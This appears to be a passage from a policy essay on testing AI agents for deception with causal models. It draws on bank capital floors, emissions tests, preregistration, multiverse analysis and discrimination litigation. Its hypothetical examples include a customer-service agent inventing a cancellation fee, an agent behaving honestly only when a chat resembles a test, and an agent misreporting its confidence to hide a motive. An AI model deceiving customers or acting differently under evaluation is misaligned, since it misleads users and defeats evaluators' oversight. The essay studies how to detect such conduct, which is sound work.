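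A standard could therefore admit evidence from inside a system on four conditions. The mapping should be of a simple kind that the standard specifies in advance, and it should fail on an untrained copy of the network. It should work for companies and fees that the evaluator didn't use to find it, and removing the supposed variable should change the agent's answers. Such evidence could help show what the agent registered about the contract. People would still have to choose the reference set and decide which outcomes to list.

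### What happened to standards for banks and cars

Banking regulators have tried to combine a standard method with banks' own models. In 2017, the Basel Committee, which agrees international banking rules, endorsed a limit called the output floor. A bank may use its own models to calculate its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital it needs, but the total cannot be less than 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's model gives €50 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion.

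CEPS's *Do Not Blame Basel* (2026) defends the floor by citing Basel Committee studies, which found that banks' figures varied more than differences in their assets could explain. The floor limits what a bank can gain from an optimistic model, though the bank can still use one to lower its figure from 100 to 72.5. It also treats a bank with very safe loans the same as one with an optimistic model once both reach the floor.

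An evaluator could apply a similar limit to a batch of chats. Suppose the standard variables give a verdict of deception in 40 of 200 chats and the developer's own model gives it in 10. With a floor of 72.5% of the standard count, the developer would have to report at least 29. That percentage has no special justification for deception, but some floor would let a developer argue for a better model without letting it clear its system entirely. The standard variables must also be sound, because the floor is calculated from the count they produce.

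Agreement on the bank floor has not lasted. *US blows the floors off Basel III*, a trade press report, says American regulators have abandoned the floors they had fought to include. European banks want their own floor weakened. CEPS replies that the American proposal of March 2026 sets no precedent, because it also removes most of the advanced modelling that the floor was meant to limit. This is a fair point about lending, but *Basel III*, a summary by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, notes that US banks could still use their own models for some market risks, with no 72.5% floor.

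The UK will apply its version from January 2027, two years later than planned. Eurofi (2026) reports that British banks may keep their existing models for market risk until 2028, in case the UK wants to align with the American rules. Countries that compete for AI companies would have a similar reason to wait and see how strict the others are.

European car makers had to use a single test, and the results became less realistic over time. Until 2017, the official test put each new type of car through a fixed sequence of speeds in a laboratory, lasting about twenty minutes. *From Laboratory to Road* (2019), a report by the International Council on Clean Transportation, compared the official carbon dioxide figures with drivers' fuel records. On average, new cars emitted about 8% more on the road than in the test in 2001, and about 39% more in 2017. Manufacturers had found ways to improve their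 test results, many of them legal. They exploited tolerances in the procedure and added features, such as engines that switch off when the car stops, that saved more fuel in the test than in ordinary driving.

A more realistic test began to replace the old one in 2017. The Council found that the gap under the new test grew from about 8% in 2018 to about 14% in 2022.

Volkswagen went further and installed software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and reduced its nitrogen oxides only then. Road tests the Council commissioned in the United States helped expose this. An AI agent might similarly learn to quote the correct fee only when a chat resembles the standard test, even if nobody designs it to.

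Evaluators could make this harder by keeping the variables fixed and changing the scenarios. They could also copy the Council's method and, each year, compare the rate of deception in the test with the rate in a sample of real chats. A growing gap would suggest that developers, or their training methods, were fitting the test. This would require access to customers' chats and contracts, which the company may have legal reasons to withhold.

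### Who would write the standard, and what it would miss

The people who know most about AI agents often work for companies that sell them, so a committee would need their help. They could also steer it towards variables that suit their products, for example by arguing that belief is too expensive to measure. To guard against this, the committee could recalculate past verdicts under every proposed change before it votes. The other members should know if dropping belief would have cleared one company's agents in thirty earlier cases. This works only if there are enough past cases, and formal tests have produced very few so far.

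Even an honest committee can't anticipate every case. Suppose the agent stops inventing fees and instead tells customers that many people who leave end up paying more. This may be true and still mislead someone whose new contract would be cheaper. The draft covers only the fee, so a check based on it would find nothing wrong. The draft also assumes that the target is a human customer, but a customer might send his own AI agent to cancel for him.

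The committee therefore needs a way to add variables. It could require anyone who proposes one to produce two chats that the current variables describe identically but in which the same intervention has different effects. This would exclude variables that make no difference to the system. As long as the additions left the old relations, payoffs and alternatives unchanged, developers could not use them to overturn a finding of intent. Critics who want to split a reward into small parts would first have to show that the system responds to the parts differently.

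As of 2026, several bodies could write a standard, but none can impose one on every developer. The joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission has the widest membership, but its standards are voluntary and take years to agree. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC write standards to support the EU's AI Act. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers, which gives these bodies more influence and companies more reason to lobby them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute have more experience of testing advanced models, but depend largely on developers' cooperation.

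One of the two government institutes could draft a set of standard variables and try it on several companies' agents before a formal standards body adopted it. A legislature could then make the set binding by citing it in an audit law like the one in Illinois. But if the law named a particular version, evaluators would have to keep using those variables until the legislature changed the law, however much the agents had changed.

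## Registering the model before the test

Even without a standard set of variables, an evaluator can commit to a causal model by writing it down before the test and giving someone else a dated copy. Researchers in medicine and economics call this registration. It is meant to stop an evaluator from calculating the verdict under several causal models and then presenting the most convenient one as the obvious choice. No registry for formal tests of deception appears to exist, so the procedure below adapts rules from those fields.

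### What to fix, and when

The record must specify every choice that could change the verdict. The table shows binding entries for the cancellation agent that invented a £60 fee, each next to a vague entry that would let the evaluator choose later.

| Choice | Vague entry | Binding entry |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Customer outcomes | Whether the customer stays; whether the chat ends within five minutes; what he believes about the fee |
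| Ranges | Level of belief | Fee, no fee or unsure |
| Reference set | Reasonable alternatives | The true answer to the same question |
| Interventions | Guarantee the outcomes | Guarantee each outcome alone, then both, in wording attached to the record |
| Changed behaviour | A meaningful difference | False claims of a fee are at least 10 percentage points rarer than in 500 chats with an irrelevant sentence of the same length |
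| Verdict | Overall judgement | Deception if all three conditions of the 2023 definition hold; no verdict if the agent misreads the guarantee in over 5% of chats |

If the evaluator plans to calculate the verdict from payoffs instead of observing the agent, the record must list the payoffs too. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026), which proposes rules for data analyses run by AI, would also have analysts record in advance what would make them distrust their own result and disclose any stake they have in it. Here, the evaluator might agree to distrust a finding of intent if the irrelevant sentence also made false claims much rarer.

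The evaluator should file the record before seeing how the agent responds to any of the interventions. According to *Identification Design* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration similarly recommends that, before learning who received which treatment, researchers in drug trials specify how they will adjust for differences between patients.

Neither the developer nor the auditor should hold the only copy of the registered model. A public registry is the simplest choice, but a developer could train its agent to pass a published test. The evaluator can instead publish a hash of the record before the test and release the record itself afterwards. A hash is a short code computed from the record, and it would almost certainly change if anyone altered a word. But an evaluator could file hashes for ten models and release only one, so the registry should publish how many records each evaluator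 has filed on each system, and release all of them after the test.

The record must also list every earlier test of the system whose results the modeller has seen. A developer's list could be very long, and leaving tests out could make the whole record worthless.

Some plans will fail, for example because the agent ends the chat as soon as it reads that the customer has already renewed. Under an international guideline on drug trials, quoted in *How to design a pre-specified statistical analysis approach to limit p-hacking* (2019), researchers should explain in advance how preliminary results might change their analysis. An evaluator could similarly register a second wording and the condition for using it. But nobody can foresee every problem, and planning for many of them is laborious. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) mentions researchers who registered ten additional plans, 368 pages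 in all, for follow-up papers. When an unforeseen change is necessary, the evaluator can report the planned result alongside the later one, as that paper describes, and give the date and reason for the change. Readers can then judge whether the change altered the verdict and whether it was justified.

### What registration has achieved in medicine and economics

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had registered before publication, which meant declaring their main outcome in advance, and none of the earlier ones had.

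Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If those twelve did not include the two successes, researchers free to choose their outcome could have reported a benefit in 14 of the 25 trials, or 56%, almost the same as the 57% before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline. They had few trials to compare, and much else changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the Institute became more involved in running the trials. The twelve trials with other positive results are better evidence, because they show how much room researchers would have had, without registration, to choose a favourable result within the same studies.

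Registration alone may do very little. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in leading economics journals. If researchers keep trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, results should pile up just above the usual significance threshold. Trials registered before they ended showed about the same pile-up as the rest.

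Just over half of the registered trials also had a detailed analysis plan. Among results close to the significance threshold, the share that just passed was about 10 percentage points lower for these trials than for registered trials without one. But the share was not significantly lower than for unregistered trials, perhaps because different kinds of researchers choose to register. The 10-point difference also disappeared at a looser significance threshold. The evidence for detailed plans is therefore promising but far from conclusive.

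Vague wording probably explains part of the disappointing record. A researcher who registers "health outcomes" rather than "incidence of cardiac arrest" can choose among dozens of measures later. About a third of the results in registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention. Also, only 29 of the 83 registered trials had registered before they began.

Even a precise record has little effect if nobody compares it with the published report. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, made that comparison for 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals endorsed a guideline under which authors should report every planned outcome and declare any changes. Goldacre and colleagues counted declared changes as correct reporting but still found discrepancies in 58 trials. The articles included 365 undeclared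 new outcomes.

The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. Checking a single trial took between one and seven hours. A registry for deception tests would therefore need paid staff to make these comparisons, and the authority to attach a correction to a published verdict.

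### When the developer already knows the answer

A heart trial takes years, so nobody can know its results when the researchers register it. An AI developer, however, can run its agent thousands of times overnight, privately try different sets of variables until it finds a causal model under which the agent doesn't count as deceptive, and only then register that model. The registration date would be genuine, but it wouldn't show how the developer chose the model.

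Honest researchers can have the same difficulty. Brodeur and colleagues registered a plan for their own study after collecting the test results but, they say, before analysing them. Because they cannot prove this, they ask readers to treat the study as exploratory.

*Optimal Pre-analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) explains mathematically why it matters when a plan is made. In its model, an analyst reports results to a decision-maker, as a drug company does to a regulator. The analyst can leave results out but cannot falsify them, and the decision-maker does not know which results exist. A plan made in advance is useful only if the two have conflicting interests and the analyst knows something the decision-maker does not. If they wanted the same thing, the analyst could explain everything afterwards.

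In one example, up to ten results may be available, and the analyst wants to show that a treatment works. The decision-maker uses a test that should wrongly approve a useless treatment 5% of the time. If she trusts whatever the analyst reports, she will approve a useless treatment nearly half the time. If she insists on seeing all ten results, she will rarely make that mistake, but she will also almost never approve a treatment that works, because some of the results usually don't exist.

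Before seeing any data, the analyst gives the decision-maker a plan that lists which results will be available and commits to reporting all of them. The decision-maker then applies the ordinary test to those results and assumes the worst about any that are missing. This keeps the error rate at 5% and detects effective treatments more often than the best rule without a plan. The analyst also has no reason to list a result that will probably be unavailable, since its absence would count against the treatment.

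A regulator could apply the same rule to tests for deception. If a developer registers three interventions and reports only two, the regulator should treat the third as if it had shown intent to deceive, and if a critic leaves one out, she should treat it as if it had cleared the system.

The plan has to come before the data because an analyst who has already seen the results will pick only the favourable ones. Kasy and Spiess show that without an earlier plan, the decision-maker cannot use the analyst's expertise and has to choose the test herself. By this reasoning, a model that a developer registers after private testing deserves no more trust than an unregistered one. A regulator who can't rule out private testing should choose the causal model herself or use a standard one.

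Kasy and Spiess's theory only partly applies here. It allows the analyst to register any test with an acceptable false positive rate, but nobody knows how often a test based on a given causal model would classify an honest system as deceptive. Evaluators could estimate this by applying the model to systems they had trained to deceive or to be honest, though a commercial agent might behave differently from either.

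Some precautions would make private testing less useful. An outside evaluator could write the causal model before getting access to the agent, or file it before the developer trains the version to be tested. Both precautions help less with later versions, because a developer can often guess from the previous agent how a new one will behave. Evaluators embedded at the company could check its list of earlier tests against its internal logs. The registry could void any verdict that followed an undeclared test.

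Running the registered test on new chats would help less than it might seem. Suppose the developer knows that its agent invents fees partly to keep chats short, and so leaves chat length out of the causal model. The agent then passes the test, as the calculation for the draft standard showed, and it would pass just as reliably on new chats.

### Registering several models and reporting every verdict

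Registration also can't help when equally careful people would register different models. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams used the same data to investigate whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. The data covered 2,053 players and 146,028 player-referee pairs. Each team decided which other factors to adjust for, such as a player's position or league, and the 29 analyses used 21 different combinations.

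Twenty teams found a significant tendency for referees to give more red cards to players with darker skin, and nine did not. Compared with the lightest-skinned players, the estimated odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned ranged from 11% lower to nearly three times as high, with a median of 31% higher. None of the analysts' expertise, prior beliefs or ratings of each other's work readily explained the differences.

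A larger project suggests that this happens with other datasets too. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five people reanalyse the data for each. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within a narrow margin of the original result.

Registration would not have removed the disagreement about red cards. All 29 teams could have registered their analyses in good faith, and a reader who saw only one analysis might have concluded that referees were biased or that there was no clear evidence of bias. For researchers who cannot recruit dozens of teams, Silberzahn and colleagues recommend methods such as multiverse analysis, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists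 the defensible options for each choice, runs the analysis for every combination, and reports all the results.

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) applied the method to fairness, where a developer can get a favourable finding by choosing how to measure it. They trained thousands of models to predict who in the United States has public health insurance. They then scored each model's fairness to different racial groups in 28 ways, varying which people they included and how they grouped them. Scores could range from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1 (completely unfair). For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.9, although the model and the fairness formula stayed the same.

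That range probably overstates the disagreement among careful evaluators, because Simson and colleagues included some practices they strongly discourage, such as leaving small racial groups out of the evaluation. They also point out that the number of possible choices is infinite, so no list is complete.

They also found that choices can matter in combination. When they varied how they built the models, the choice of cut-off score alone explained only 8% of the variation in fairness, but its combination with how they split the data for training and testing explained another 31%. An evaluator who changed one choice at a time could miss such an effect.

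A multiverse analysis should add little work to a formal test of intent, because most of the alternative models need only a recalculation. A new variable, however, may need a new experiment. The evaluator should register all the models in advance and report every verdict, whichever side it favours.

### Why one conviction in four is not a probability

The war game with the added reward for defending is a small example. The modeller can give the reward its own variable or make it part of the signaller's utility, and can include the truce among the alternatives or leave it out. These two choices produce four models, and earlier calculations give the verdict for each.

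| | Without the truce | With the truce |
|---|---|---|
| Reward has its own variable | Deception | No deception |
| Reward is part of the utility | No deception | No deception |

If a system counts as deceptive under one of four causal models, its developer can't claim on that basis that there is only a 25% chance it was deceptive. The four models are on the list because someone thought of them. Nobody drew them at random from a larger collection or showed that each is equally likely to be the right one.

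The share of models that give a guilty verdict can also change completely when an auditor learns more. Suppose the signaller never had the option of a truce. The two models that include a truce are then wrong, and one of the other two gives a guilty verdict. If the auditor can also guarantee the reward without changing anything else, that is a good reason to give the reward its own variable, which leaves only that model. If a truce was available, the same reasoning leaves only a model that gives a not-guilty verdict. The original share is one in four in both cases.

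Either side can shift the count by adding models that favour it. The developer could add two reference sets that leave out honesty. One contains only the policy of always retreating, which earns at most 3.6 even with both the reward and "no attack" guaranteed, compared with 4.40 for always defending. The other also contains the truce, and with this set the reward is a sufficient reason to defend if the reward has its own variable. If the reward is part of the utility, neither alternative comes close to 4.40. Combining the two new sets with the two ways of treating the reward gives four more verdicts of no deception, so only one model in eight now gives a verdict of deception.

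The critic could instead keep the original reference sets and split the reward into two equal parts, and then into four. Both versions lead to a conviction with or without the truce, by the same calculation as for the medal and the promotion. This adds four convictions, so five of the eight models now lead to a conviction.

The additions can all describe the payoffs accurately, but most repeat a point the menu already covered. Splitting a reward into four parts raises nearly the same question as splitting it into two. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) includes instructions for reviewing such a menu that could help here. The reviewer must merge equivalent choices and keep apart those that raise different questions, without using the results. For the war game, a reviewer might allow at most one split of the reward, and would probably reject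 both of the developer's new reference sets because they leave out honesty.

A short list of models is also easier to judge. *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024) compares a study that reports 250 alternative analyses, 10 of which contradict its main finding, with a study that reports only two, one of which contradicts its main finding. An expert would need a long time to decide whether the choices behind the 10 were reasonable, but could examine the single contrary analysis properly.

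The evaluator should publish the grid of verdicts, without a headline percentage, and state which choices the verdict depends on. In the war game, readers would learn that the signaller counts as deceptive only if the reward has its own variable and no truce was available. They could then ask for evidence on both points. But they could not tell whether the evaluator had left out a better model, so someone with an interest in finding one should be able to propose additions before the test.

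## Letting an opponent attack the model and offer a rival one

Whoever dislikes the verdict usually has the most reason to look for a better causal model. Courts rely on that motive when they let each side attack the other's evidence, and evaluators of AI could do the same. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused a crash. The lawyer needs to be able to justify his causal model, and his opponent needs to know what counts as a legitimate attack on it.

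The opponent has to show that the model under attack gets something wrong, or can't represent something that matters to the dispute. Showing that another model exists is not enough, because different people can build reasonable models of the same event with different variables. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a serious road accident. A traffic engineer might blame the design of the road, an educator poor driving lessons, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up.

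### What counts as a legitimate attack

Some attacks are about facts. In 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) describes how the blame shifted. The police first blamed Herzberg, then attention turned to the distracted safety driver. Volvo, which built the car, said Uber had switched off a Volvo system that would have prevented the crash. The maker of the car's laser sensor said its product could detect a pedestrian but did not decide when to brake.

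Kacianka and Pretschner draw three simplified causal models of such a car. In one, the safety driver can change the car's path. In another, no arrow runs from her to the path, so nothing she does can count as a cause of the crash. A missing arrow is a strong assumption, and drawing the model lets other people see it and test it, in this case by pressing the brake.

An opponent can also attack the choice of variables. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a man who dies just before his 80th birthday. A variable for whether he dies then or lives on has a value only if he was born, so we can't use the model to show that his birth caused his death. Similarly, a variable for whether a customer accepts or rejects an agent's answer has no value if the agent says nothing.

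They also describe a train that can reach a station by a left or a right track. Separate variables for "takes the left track" and "takes the right track" can't vary independently, because the train can't be on both. Replacing them with variables for whether each track is blocked fixes this, since those can vary independently. An opponent who finds a fault like this should propose the fix along with the objection.

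The opponent should examine a normality ordering especially closely. Halpern and Hitchcock warn that a modeller can defeat any claim of causation by ranking what actually happened as more normal than every situation needed to test the claim. The opponent should therefore ask whether the ranking is based on what usually happens, what is morally acceptable, what an institution's rules allow, or how something is supposed to function. For example, a court could treat a broken seat belt as a cause of death if the belt fell below the legal standard, but would probably blame the circumstances if the belt met the standard and broke under extreme force. A developer who calls false answers normal because most chatbots give them is relying on what usually happens, and a critic could reply with the developer's own published rules.

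### A review procedure

No established procedure appears to exist for challenging the causal model in a deception test. One could have five steps.

1. The evaluator gives the opponent the registered model, the data and the code.
2. The opponent runs interventions on the same version of the system, including ones that the evaluator did not try.
3. The opponent submits a specific objection or a complete rival model, with a reason for each change.
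4. Where the two models predict different behaviour, a third party runs an experiment whose design both sides have accepted.
5. A reviewer publishes a finding that separates what the experiments settled from what remains a choice of description.

Courts already have detailed advice on the first step. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression and Advanced Statistical Models* (2025), written for American judges, recommends that each side document all its statistical work well enough for the other side to reproduce it. An expert should disclose every variable used in any analysis, including those left out of the final one, and the people who compiled the data should answer the other side's technical questions. In a deception test, these disclosures would reveal models that the evaluator tried and abandoned.

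The cancellation agent that invented a £60 fee illustrates the later steps. The auditor finds that the agent intended the customer to stay. The developer submits the rival model that adds a truthful answer with a discount. Under that model, keeping the customer is a side effect.

The two models predict different behaviour if a quick chat is guaranteed. The agent then values the true answer with a discount slightly more than the false answer, and the false answer more than the plain true answer. The auditor's model therefore predicts that the agent will keep inventing the fee, while the developer's predicts that it will tell the truth and offer the discount. A third party can test these predictions by telling the agent that the company has already logged the chat as finished on time.

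If the agent still invents the fee, the developer's model is wrong, perhaps because the agent cannot offer discounts or gains less from them than the developer claimed. If the agent switches to the discount, the developer has shown that the discount was a real option, but the auditor can still argue for comparing the lie only with the plain truth. No further experiment would resolve that disagreement, so the reviewer should publish both verdicts, each with its reference set.

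### When to stop refining the model

Either side could keep proposing changes indefinitely. Halpern and Hitchcock's stability test, which favours a model once adding variables no longer changes the verdict, can serve as a stopping rule.

The war game with a reward for defending shows how two motivated modellers could produce an alternating series.

| Turn | Change to the model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
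| 1 | Developer includes the reward in the signaller's utility | No deception |
| 2 | Critic gives the reward its own variable | Deception |
| 3 | Developer adds a truce to the alternatives | No deception |
| 4 | Critic splits the reward into a medal and a promotion, worth 0.75 each | Deception |
| 5 | Developer adds an alliance, worth 3.70 | No deception |
| 6 | Critic splits the medal into parts worth 0.60 and 0.15 | Deception |

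The last two turns are new. Always defending is worth 4.40. The alliance also prevents an attack but earns no reward for defending. Guaranteeing the medal raises the alliance's value to 4.45, above the value of always defending, so the medal alone is a sufficient reason to defend. Once the critic has split the medal, guaranteeing its larger part raises the alliance's value only to 4.30, which is below 4.40. Guaranteeing both that part and "no attack" makes honesty worth 4.41, so the two are joint reasons, and the signaller intended to prevent the attack.

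In this series, the critic gets every verdict of deception by adding variables, and from the third turn on the developer gets every verdict of no deception by adding alternatives. The developer has little choice, because adding variables can't remove a finding of intent while the payoffs, probabilities and reference set stay the same. If both sides could only add variables, the verdict could change at most once, from no deception to deception, and would then stay that way however weak the case for the added variable.

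When the dispute is about intent, the stopping rule should therefore count a new variable only if the system behaves differently when someone changes that variable alone, and a new alternative only if the system can actually choose it. Under this rule, an acquittal is informative if a determined critic fails to overturn it, and a conviction is informative if the developer tries and fails to find a real alternative that would overturn it.

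A verdict can also survive many refinements only because they were unlikely to change it. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that adding steps along an existing causal path doesn't change verdicts of causation, as when a modeller adds a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire. A verdict is more likely to change when a new variable creates a new path. A developer could add variables for the customer receiving the message, opening it and reading it, and then claim that the verdict had survived three refinements, but the reviewer should give that claim no weight.

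Halpern and Hitchcock's rule refers to every later model in the series, and nobody can check them all. A reviewer could instead set a deadline and let the verdict stand once neither side can support another change. The reviewer could then reopen the case if someone later produces a change that meets the condition.

### Critics who only name a missing variable

American courts have long dealt with rival statistical models, especially in disputes over intentional discrimination at work. The usual method is regression, which estimates how an outcome such as salary varies with each of several factors while the others stay the same. The employer can nearly always name a factor that the employees' expert left out.

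The leading case is *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), brought in 1971 by black employees of North Carolina's agricultural extension service and others. Hersch and Bullock (2014) report in *The Use and Misuse of Econometric Evidence in Employment Discrimination Cases* that a regression compared employees with the same job title, education and length of service. Black employees earned $331 a year less than white ones in 1974 and $395 less in 1975, about 3% of the average salary. The lower courts refused to accept this as proof of discrimination because the regression left out other factors that might affect pay.

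The Supreme Court disagreed, holding, "Normally, failure to include variables will affect the analysis' probativeness, not its admissibility." A court should usually admit the evidence and then decide how much weight to give it. In a footnote, the Court said that some regressions could be too incomplete to admit at all, but Bloomberg Law's *US Supreme Court Again Strikes Down a Regression Model* reports that most courts largely ignored this exception.

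The employer's objections were also weak. A missing factor can create a false appearance of discrimination only if it affects pay and differs between the groups. When the employees' expert added job performance, the gap grew to $475. The evidence showed that black employees were not concentrated in the counties that contributed less to salaries.

Later courts often required critics to do more than name a missing variable. In *Sobel v. Yeshiva University* (1987), a New York trial court reconsidered a pay claim in light of *Bazemore*. According to the National Academies, the appeals court held the next year that a defendant must show that each factor it wants to include is relevant and would weaken the evidence of a pay gap. In *Allen v. Seidman* (1989), another court was sceptical of a defendant who complained about a missing variable but never submitted an analysis that included it. A California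 court took a similar view in *Buchanan v. Tata* (2017).

Other courts asked for less proof from the party attacking a model. In a case against the retailer Sears, the government's regressions showed that women were less likely than comparable men to get commission sales jobs. The trial court gave the regressions less weight because they left out qualities such as friendliness, assertiveness and physical appearance. It accepted that these qualities were hard to measure but, according to Hersch and Bullock, did not make Sears prove that they differed between men and women. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1988, two years after *Bazemore*.

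Hersch and Bullock also looked at 74 federal decisions from 2000 to 2013 in which the plaintiff had presented a regression. Plaintiffs got a favourable result in 30 of them, and in 15 of the 47 where omitted variables came up. After adjusting for some features of the cases, Hersch and Bullock found that plaintiffs were 28.8 percentage points less likely to succeed if the court mentioned a criticism of omitted variables, the sample or statistical significance, and also 28.8 points less likely if the defendant presented its own regression. Criticising a plaintiff's regression may therefore hurt the plaintiff's chances as much as presenting a rival one.

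The study can't show that the criticisms caused the losses. Weak regressions probably attract more criticism, and Hersch and Bullock often couldn't tell whether a criticism was valid. Only eight of the decisions mentioned none of the three, so the comparison group is small.

Even a critic who submits a rival model can use variables that explain nothing. In a case about car loans and race, the defendant added 67 variables for the month in which each loan was made. The p-value, which measures how surprising the racial difference would be if only chance were at work, rose from 0.073 to 0.107, past the 0.10 cutoff that economists often use. Hersch and Bullock calculated that the 67 variables were statistically irrelevant as a group. Before letting a rival model weaken the verdict in a deception test, a reviewer could similarly check whether it predicts the system's behaviour better than the original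 model.

### Who should have to prove what

The rule in *Sobel* has some support in the theory of persuasion. Burkovskaya and Starkov show that data on further variables can refute a causal model only if the model contains a false or reversed link. Leaving variables out is not enough. A critic who says that an auditor forgot a variable should therefore explain which link is wrong as a result.

They also contrast causal claims with general claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan can refute but no number of white swans can prove. Causal claims are often easier to establish than to refute. A critic who used a few correlations to claim that a chatbot's flattery increases sales would therefore have an unfair advantage if the developer had to disprove the claim. The critic should instead have to ask for an experiment that randomly varies the flattery, and a developer who refuses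 should have to explain the correlation.

In a dispute about intent, the condition on the stopping rule already requires each side to justify the kind of change that helps it. In a dispute about what caused a single outcome, added detail usually helps the developer if the circumstances were normal. The developer should then have to show that the detail is accurate, and a critic who calls the circumstances unusual should have to identify the norm the circumstances broke.

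These burdens are fair only if both sides can get the evidence. In *Boykin v. Georgia Pacific* (1983), an employer criticised the plaintiffs' analysis for leaving out certain factors, although it used everything on the company's application forms. The court found the criticism inadequate. Similarly, a developer shouldn't be able to defeat an outside evaluator's analysis by pointing to a variable in logs that the developer has refused to release.

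Sometimes two models will pass every test that anyone can run. If the reviewer had to choose one, the party without the burden of proof would win by default. It would be more accurate to report that the verdict depends on which model is chosen, and let whoever uses the verdict decide what to do about that.

### A variable that may be part of the wrong

Adding a variable can also hide the conduct that a test is supposed to detect. Suppose a company promotes men more readily than women and pays everyone of the same rank equally. A regression that includes rank will show no pay gap, because rank accounts for the difference in pay even though discrimination affected who got each rank. Lawyers call such a variable tainted. In a case against Microsoft in 2018, a court accepted an expert's decision to leave out two variables that gender bias might have affected. But in *Ottaviani v. State University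 of New York*, a court allowed rank as a variable because the university had shown that it did not discriminate when appointing people to ranks or promoting them.

The best-known recent dispute of this kind is *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), a group opposed to racial preferences, accused Harvard of intentionally discriminating against Asian American applicants. Harvard's admissions staff gave each applicant a "personal rating" for qualities such as kindness and courage, based partly on essays and recommendations. On average, Asian Americans got lower personal ratings than white applicants. The economist Peter Arcidiacono, SFFA's expert, left the rating out of his main model because he thought race had influenced it. David Card, Harvard's expert, included it because he thought it contained real information about applicants.

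In Card's model with the rating, being Asian American lowered an applicant's chance of admission by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Without the rating, the same model gave a statistically significant reduction of about a third of a point. Harvard was admitting roughly 6% or 7% of applicants, so this reduction was about a twentieth of an average applicant's chance. Arcidiacono's model, which also excluded groups such as recruited athletes and the children of alumni, gave a larger reduction.

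The trial judge, Allison Burroughs, considered the results with and without the rating and found in 2019 that Harvard had not intentionally discriminated against Asian Americans. She thought the difference in ratings might partly reflect what teachers and counsellors wrote, and she did not rule out some unconscious bias. An appeals court upheld her decision in 2020.

The burden of proof matters here. Hersch and Bullock quote a decision from Washington, DC, that requires courts to exclude a possibly tainted variable unless clear evidence shows that it rests on consistently applied neutral factors. If the courts in Boston had followed that rule, Harvard might have had to prove that race did not affect the rating before its expert could use it.

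In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard without deciding which regression was right. It held that the university's use of race in admissions was unlawful because its goals were too vague to measure, it used race as a negative and relied on stereotypes, and it had no logical end point. The majority also cited a finding that considering race had reduced the number of Asian Americans admitted by 11.1%. In doing so, the Court in effect used a different reference set from the experts. The 11.1% figure compared Harvard's system with one that ignored race, whereas the experts' models compared Asian American applicants with similar white ones.

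A developer could introduce a tainted variable into a test of deception. Suppose the developer argues that an agent gives false answers when its confidence is low, and measures confidence by asking the agent. If the agent reports low confidence whenever a false answer would earn it more reward, the variable will hide the motive. An auditor can check for this by changing the reward while keeping the evidence the same, and seeing whether the reported confidence changes. The experts in the Harvard case had only past admissions records and couldn't run a comparable experiment.

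### Four ways to hear experts

Courts and scientists have several formats for disputes between experts, which differ in who builds the models and whether anyone collects new evidence.

| Format | Who builds the models | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side hires experts | Each side separately | A strong motive to find errors | A minor fault can look fatal |
| The court appoints an expert | One neutral person | No client to please | One person's assumptions can decide the case |
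| Experts testify together | Each side, after comparing notes | Quickly shows where they really disagree | The more confident speaker may dominate |
| Adversarial collaboration | Both sides and a neutral team | New experiments on the disputed points | Slow, and both sides must agree to take part |

In US federal courts, either side can question a court-appointed expert and still call its own experts. The National Academies suggest that each party could propose a short list of candidates and strike some names from the other's list. They expect a neutral expert to improve the evidence given by the parties' own experts, because each side then has to persuade someone who understands the subject. They also acknowledge the view that no expert is truly neutral.

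When experts testify together, a practice lawyers call hot-tubbing, they usually meet first to write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about, then answer the judge's questions side by side. For a deception test, the statement could list every difference between the two causal models. There is little evidence on whether the format reduces bias, and the National Academies cite only one study of it.

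Adversarial collaboration goes further, because the opponents design an experiment together. In 2025, *Nature* published the Cogitate Consortium's test of two theories of consciousness. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly parts of a system affect each other, and the theory's supporters expect to find consciousness mainly at the back of the brain's cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the cortex playing a central part.

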